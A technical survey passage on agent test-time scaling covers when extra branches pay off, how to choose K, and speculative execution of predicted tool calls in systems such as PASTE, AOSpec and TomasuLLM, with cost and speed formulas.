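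Even three branches may improve results too little to justify their cost. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7 three times on each of 500 bugs and had the same model pick a result. Success rose from 75.5% to 75.9% at 3.5 times the cost, although a perfect selector would have reached 82.2%. A single run reached 77.2% with the help of a small trained model that called for alternative actions at about 3% of the steps. This took 1.09 times the cost, not counting the small model itself. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both methods raised success from 72.6% to 74.3%, at 4.19 and 1.13 times the cost respectively. The gains are not much larger than the normal variation between runs, but the difference in cost is large.

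Switching to a different model may also be better value than running a second branch. In the programming test by Yang and colleagues, GLM-5 solved 66% of the problems with one attempt for $0.10 each and 81% with two attempts for $0.21 each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99% with one attempt for about a cent each.

### Longer runs before more runs

When the budget is fixed, adding branches can leave each one with too few steps to finish. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this on OSWorld by dividing step budgets among different numbers of agents. At the smallest budgets, one agent did best. Four agents sharing 200 steps scored 4.25 points more than a single agent with 100 steps. The largest gain, 6.38 points, came from ten agents sharing 1,000 steps.

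For coding agents, *SWE-Lego* (2026) compares longer runs with more runs for the same waiting time. Longer runs helped more at first because the agent could test its work and correct mistakes. The benefit levelled off at around 100 to 140 turns, after which adding branches and choosing among them worked better. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds that general-purpose agents also reach a limit, beyond which longer runs often become unstable and less successful. Extra branches don't fully make up for this because selection is imperfect.

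A builder should therefore look at why single runs fail. If many of them reach the step limit while still making progress, it is better to raise the limit before adding branches. If they finish with a wrong answer, more steps probably won't help.

### Choosing K

The following procedure needs no formula, because it measures the effect of correlated branches directly:

1. Work out what one more branch costs, including its share of selection and any cancellation fees it will cause. Put a rough dollar value on a correct commit and a rough cost on a wrong one.
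2. Collect about 30 finished tasks whose correct results are known, and run the agent eight times on each. At $0.72 a run, this costs about $170. Record whether each run was correct.
3. Try a higher step limit and a stronger model on the same tasks with K = 1. If either gives a better result for the money, start from there.
4. For each K from one to eight, repeatedly draw K of the recorded runs for every task, let the selector choose, and count the correct and wrong commits. Include K = 1 without a selector. Thirty tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but much of the error affects every K in the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable.
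5. Choose the K with the highest value after subtracting the cost of the branches. If the value is negative even at K = 1, improve the selector or have a person approve each commit.
6. If the selector can judge a finished branch by itself and nobody is waiting, run the branches one at a time and stop at the first one it accepts. If somebody is waiting, start two and add more only if both fail. Run all K at once if the delay costs more than the extra runs, or if the selector has to compare them.
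7. Let each branch finish unless recorded runs show that an early score predicts the winner on the same task.
8. Repeat the measurement after any change of model or selector.

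## Starting likely next steps early to save time

Lossless speculation uses extra branches to start predicted steps while a slow model or tool is still running. This produces the same result sooner, whereas best-of-K uses extra branches to get a better result.

### A head start on the next call

Ye and colleagues treat everything an agent waits for as a call that returns a result, whether the call goes to a tool, a model or a person. Their method, Speculative Actions, works in four steps:

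1. The system makes the real call and, at the same time, asks a fast model for K guesses at the result.
2. For each guess, it works out which call the agent would make next and starts that call early.
3. When the real result arrives, it works out which call the agent actually makes next.
4. If that call is already running or finished, the system uses it and discards the others. If not, it discards them all and makes the call as usual.

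In a chess game between two agents, White's model works on a move while a faster model guesses the three most likely moves, and Black's model starts to analyze a reply to each. If White plays one of the three, Black's model continues the analysis it has already started for that move, and the system stops the other two. If White plays something else, the system stops all three and Black's model starts from the beginning. Either way, Black replies to the move White actually made.

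The method assumes that the guesses lead to the right next call at least some of the time. A guess can be wrong in its details as long as the agent would still make the same call. The method also assumes that the system can run several calls at once and drop the unneeded ones without any visible effect. Emails and payments therefore cannot be started early, and competing branches have to hold them back too.

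### What one-step guessing can save

If each guess independently has probability p of leading to the right next call, the chance that at least one of K guesses does so has the same formula as coverage:

p(K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Over a long run, the share of time saved is

time saved = F × p(K) / (1 + p(K))

where F is a speed factor: the average length of a real call, divided by the average length of a real call plus that of a guess. If a real call takes nine seconds and a guess takes one, F is 0.9.

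The formula divides by 1 + p(K) because the system does not guess at every step. After a match, the next call is already running, and the system waits for it without guessing its result. A match therefore covers two steps and a miss covers one, so on average each round of guessing covers 1 + p(K) steps and produces p(K) matches. Each match saves F times the length of a call.

With p = 0.25 and three guesses, p(K) is 1 − 0.75³, or 0.578. Dividing by 1.578 gives 0.366, and multiplying by a speed factor of 0.9 gives a saving of 33%. Ye and colleagues also derive the extra cost, assuming that cost rises with running time and that all the guesses lead to different calls:

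extra cost = K − (K + F) × p(K) / (1 + p(K))

| Guesses (K) | Chance of a match | Time saved | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 18% | 62% |
| 2 | 44% | 27% | 112% |
| 3 | 58% | 33% | 157% |
| 5 | 76% | 39% | 245% |

Going from three guesses to five saves another six points of time and adds 88 points of cost.

The measured time saving in chess was smaller than the formula suggests. GPT-5 chose moves at high reasoning effort and guessed them at low effort. Over five runs of 30 steps, at least one of three guesses matched the chosen move 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. At that match rate, the formula gives a 35% saving if guesses are instant. Slow guesses could explain the whole gap only if each took about 80% as long as choosing a move.

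Another cause, according to Ye and colleagues, is that a correct guess saves little when the resulting position needs hardly any analysis. The formula also assumes that the length of a call is unrelated to how easy its result is to guess. In practice, an obvious move is probably both quick to choose and easy to predict, so correct guesses tend to come where there is less time to save. The 33% in the example is therefore optimistic.

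Customer service gives agents longer to work ahead, because a customer takes about 30 seconds to type a message. On τ-bench's retail tasks, various guessers correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the tool calls that the customer's next message would require. The low-budget guessers needed only two or three seconds. Ye and colleagues estimate that in roughly a third of turns, the agent could answer without waiting for its tools.

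On research questions that required Wikipedia searches, three guesses included the right next call up to 46% of the time. Stronger guessers often did worse on these questions because they varied the wording of their queries more, and only an exact match counted.

### Guessing further ahead

One-step guessing can save at most half the time. Even if every guess is right and instant, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The second call can run alongside the first, but the system makes no guess during the second call, so the third has to wait for the second to finish.

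Guessing several steps deep removes this limit. The system also guesses what the early call will return, starts the call after that, and so on. Papers use the letter k for both the number of alternative guesses and the number of steps ahead. Here, K is always the number of alternatives (breadth), and D is the number of steps ahead (depth). If a real call always takes c seconds and a guess always takes g, continuous guessing with one guess per step saves

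time saved = p × (1 − g/c)

over a long run. The ceiling rises to 100% because a match no longer uses up the next chance to guess. The system can't run ahead without limit, since it has time for only about c/g guesses before the real result arrives.

With p = 0.25 and calls that take nine times as long as guesses, deep guessing saves 22% of the time instead of 18%, but raises the extra cost from 62% to 325%. With p = 0.8, it saves 71% instead of 40% and raises the extra cost from 16% to 160%. Deep guessing is therefore worth considering mainly when guesses are usually right.

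The next steps of agents that use a command line are usually hard to predict. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a predicted chain of calls matched what agents did on Terminal-Bench. The match rate was 20.9% for one step, 2.4% for three and 1.2% for five. In a separate test, going from one candidate to 32 raised accuracy on the next call only from 11.0% to 23.7%.

A fixed depth also wastes money because some parts of a task are much more predictable than others. *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (Guan, Lan and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the depth during the task. A cheap agent drafts the next D steps, and the main agent checks them all in parallel by writing its own version of each. At the first disagreement, the system adopts the main agent's step, cancels everything after it and starts drafting again.

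Across 312 multi-step tasks from the OpenAGI benchmark, the number of steps the cheap agent got right before a disagreement ranged, on average, from 1.6 to 3.5 within a single task. The system keeps retraining a small model in the background to predict this number from past disagreements. A user who cares more about speed can add a step or two to each prediction.

With GPT-4.1-mini on these tasks, always drafting six steps took 10% less time than always drafting two, but cost 92% more. Adding two steps to the learned depth was as fast as always drafting six, and cost 25% more than always drafting two.

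### Guessing calls, results or both

A system can guess the tool call that the main model is about to write, or the result that a running tool is about to return. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, give the most that one correct guess can save in each case:

- guessing the call: the smaller of the tool's time and the model's time minus the guess
- guessing the result: the smaller of the model's time and the tool's time minus the guess

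Suppose the shop's test suite takes 60 seconds, the model takes five seconds to write a call, and a guess takes one second. Guessing the call lets the tests start four seconds earlier. Guessing the result saves five seconds, because the model can write its next call while the tests run. Both savings are small compared with the 60-second test run. Chaining the two guesses can save more, but both have to be right.

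The share of time an agent spends waiting for tools varies by task. *SPORK* (2026) puts it at 16% for customer-service tasks, 19% for GAIA and 37% for BrowseComp. *Act While Thinking* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 36% for scientific questions, 50% for deep research and 60% for coding. A system that hides only tool time can't reduce total time by more than these shares.

The number of correct guesses is also a poor measure of the time saved. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Chen and colleagues examined, 17% of calls lasted at least a second, and these took up 97% of tool time. A guesser that predicted every call under a second but none of the longer ones would have an 83% success rate and hide only 3% of tool time.

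PASTE, the system that Sui and colleagues built, guesses an agent's next tool calls from patterns in past runs. Each pattern lists the preceding tools, the tool likely to come next, a rule for filling in its arguments, and a probability. In one pattern, the agent opens the first address in the results after a successful web search, with probability 0.9. Such rules work because agents often copy arguments from earlier output. In 95% of cases, the address of the page an agent visited appeared in the preceding search result. In coding runs, agents immediately followed 55% of successful file edits with a terminal command, typically to run the tests.

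PASTE runs its guessed calls only on spare computing capacity and stops them as soon as real work needs that capacity. If the agent makes a call that matches a guess already running, PASTE gives that guess full priority and lets it finish. *B-PASTE* (Song, 2026) extends this from single calls to short sequences of future calls. It keeps a few possible sequences and ranks them by how much they would shorten the whole task. A search that lets three later steps begin may rank above a more likely search that lets none begin.

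Li and colleagues improve the guesser by giving it a memory of past runs, including its own wrong guesses. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this raised one-guess accuracy from 16.3% to 40.0%. On WebArena's websites, where agents repeat themselves less, accuracy rose only from 19.8% to 23.7%. The system starts an action early only if it is read-only.

AOSpec, from Chen and colleagues, predicts both tool calls and their results. While a tool runs, a small model drafts up to five possible results, and the main model starts writing its next call from each. AOSpec ranks the results to draft by their probability multiplied by the time the tool is likely to take. In one comparison, this hid 60.5 seconds of latency per task, while ranking by probability alone hid 47.6.

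AOSpec also runs up to eight guessed calls in isolated copies of the environment, and it can start a slow call several steps early without predicting the steps in between. It keeps the result if the agent later makes exactly that call and the files haven't changed. For example, it could start the shop's tests while the agent still has three files to read, since reading the files doesn't change them. With 32 candidates, it predicted a call ten steps away 7.7% of the time, whereas almost no predicted chain of ten calls would match.

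| System | What it guesses | Main result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Actions | The result of the current call | 19.5% less time | Five runs of chess |
| Dynamic Speculative Planning | The agent's next D steps | About 30% lower cost at similar speed | 492 tasks from two benchmarks |
| PASTE | The next tool call and its arguments | 48.5% less time | Research and coding tasks, against other serving systems |
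| B-PASTE | Short sequences of future calls | Up to 1.4 times as fast | Preliminary internal test on small local computers |
| AOSpec | Tool calls and tool results | 11.8% to 32.5% less time | Replays of recorded Terminal-Bench runs |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks and baselines differ. AOSpec, for example, saved 11.8% when the main model took 20 milliseconds per token and 32.5% when it took 1 millisecond, because tools take up a larger share of the total time when the model is faster. In the same replays, Speculative Actions saved almost nothing in most settings. With a model that took 10 milliseconds per token, the median task went from 229 seconds to 226, because the early tool calls could overlap only with the short time the model spent writing. Chess suits the method better because every call is a long model call.

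PASTE's 48.5% reduction in task time is harder to explain. Sui and colleagues report that tools ran 1.8 times as fast. If tools take 35% to 61% of the time, that speedup alone would shorten a task by only 16% to 27%. The rest may come from shorter queues on busy servers or from the choice of baseline.

### Running ahead while files change

A coding agent's slowest calls are often builds and test suites, which write files as well as read them. A system limited to read-only calls can't start these early. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, allow it by running calls out of order but committing them in order, as processors do with instructions. Their system works as follows:

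1. Draft: a small model guesses the agent's next tool call. A second model predicts the output, so the first can draft the following call without waiting.
2. Run: each drafted call runs in a private copy-on-write overlay, which holds any changes it makes.
3. Record: the system notes the version of every file the call reads. It also notes failed lookups, because a file that didn't exist then may exist later.
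4. Check: when the agent makes its real call, the system runs four checks. The drafted call must be the same as the real one, everything it read must still be current, its recorded output must be intact, and the system must still be able to apply its changes.
5. Commit: if all four checks pass, the agent receives the output and the changes become permanent. The system commits calls strictly in the agent's own order. If a check fails, it discards the overlay and runs the call normally.

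The agent never sees the predicted output. If the prediction is wrong, the call can still commit with its real output, and the system discards only the later calls it drafted from the prediction.

Suppose TomasuLLM starts the shop's tests while the agent is still editing the file that calculates discounts. The tests read the old version of the file, and the system records that version. Once the edit commits, the recorded version is out of date, so the system discards the result and reruns the tests. If the agent had instead edited a help page that the tests never read, the early result would still be valid.

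Some calls can't be run early. TomasuLLM never runs a guessed edit, because the right text depends on what the agent has just read. It also doesn't send anything over the network or restart a shared server early, because an overlay can't contain the effects. It holds back any call whose reads it can't trace, too. If a test needs a restarted server, TomasuLLM can prepare the overlay in advance but starts the test only after the restart commits.

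TomasuLLM made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 1.35 times as fast on 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 1.27 times as fast on 18 very long coding tasks from SWE-Marathon. In seven of the long tasks, the agent reached the six-hour limit with TomasuLLM, without it, or both, so Yu and colleagues compared how long each set-up took to reach the same point. A one-step, read-only system that they modeled on PASTE was 1.16 times as fast as the ordinary agent on the long tasks.

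The speedup depended mostly on the share of time spent on tools. It averaged 1.07 times on long tasks where tools took less than 15% of the time, and 1.60 times where they took more than 40%. Depth was again limited, as no drafted chain had more than four consecutive calls accepted.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 checks from the long tasks and found no case where the system had wrongly accepted a result. With 95% confidence, the rate of wrong acceptances is therefore below 0.075%, which still allows for about six in the longest session of 7,677 calls. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after the early call had read it, and the system handled all of them correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 41.7% of tasks both with and without TomasuLLM, so early execution caused no visible loss of quality.

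The speedup takes a lot of extra computing. The drafting models used 90% as much GPU time as the main agent, and the sandboxes used 56% more processor time. A team could instead use that extra GPU time to run nearly a whole second branch and keep the better result. TomasuLLM therefore makes most sense when somebody is waiting and a single run is already reliable enough.

The time saved also depends on the quality of the drafts. The system accepted 42% of them in these tests, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it would save no time if it accepted fewer than about 20%. Preparing and checking a draft typically takes one to three seconds, so starting a very short call early seldom helps.

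### When a guess is worth its cost

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* gives a rule for deciding whether to start a step early. Let p be the chance of a match, V the value of the time saved, and W the cost of the early step. A setting u runs from 0, when money matters most, to 1, when speed does. The system starts the step if

pV − (1 − p)W ≥ (1 − u)W

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the threshold it must reach. The threshold falls to zero when only speed matters.

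In one of the paper's examples, an agent is still reading a document to list its topics, and the system could start researching the topic it expects. The research step reads 500 tokens and writes 1,000. At $3 and $15 per million tokens, it costs $0.0165. Starting early would save five seconds, worth one cent each, so V is $0.05. If the chance of a match is 40%, the expected gain is

0.4 × $0.05 − 0.6 × $0.0165 = $0.0101

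The threshold is $0.00825 at u = 0.5, so the system starts the step, but it rises to $0.0165 at u = 0, so the system waits. If the chance of a match is 73%, the gain is about $0.032 and the system starts the step at any setting of u.

The method isn't strictly lossless, because by default it also accepts a guess that is close enough in meaning to the real input. Builders who need identical results should require an exact match, since wrong predictions in the SPECMEM tests also scored very high on similarity.

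The rule counts the cost of the early step only after a miss, because after a match the agent would have run that step anyway. The paper criticizes Speculative Actions and B-PASTE for counting the cost of every guess. That criticism fits the rule Ye and colleagues use to choose among guesses, which subtracts a fixed cost for each one. But their formula for total cost accounts for reused work, so the extra cost is zero with one guess that is always right and instant.

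The criticism doesn't apply to B-PASTE, whose penalty is the extra time a guessed sequence takes when other guesses run alongside it, not the price of tokens. Song also multiplies this penalty by the chance that the guess is right, which makes sense because the delay matters only if the agent uses the result.

The system pays for the fast model's guess every time but wastes the early step only after a miss, so each way of charging is right for one of these expenses. In the research example, charging for the step every time would require a 33% chance of a match. The paper's rule requires between 25% and 50%, depending on u, so the choice of u can matter more than the choice between the two ways of charging.

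With more than one guess, the system always wastes some work. If all K guesses lead to different steps, at most one can match, so at least K − 1 are useless even when the system guesses correctly. The paper calls this "a different decision regime" and doesn't work out a rule for it. Applying the formula to the whole set, with the combined chance of a match and a single W, gives the wrong answer. If P is the chance that one of the K guesses matches, the system wastes K − P steps on average, so the expected gain is

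PV − (K − P)W

The original rule still works if the system applies it to each guess separately. Suppose three possible topics have chances of 40%, 30% and 10%. Starting the first step adds $0.0101 to the expected gain, starting the second adds $0.0035, and starting the third subtracts $0.0099. With u = 0.5, only the first reaches the threshold. If the system instead used the combined chance and one W, it would calculate a gain of $0.037 from all three, and every additional guess would look worthwhile.

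This calculation leaves out the cost of making the guesses and assumes that extra calls don't slow anything else down. That assumption is reasonable for a team that pays a model provider per call and stays well below its rate limits. On a team's own busy servers, even a correct guess can delay other users' requests. The paper doesn't settle this case, and it tests the rule only on simulated data. A team in that position should start guesses only on idle machines, as PASTE does, and stop them when real work arrives.
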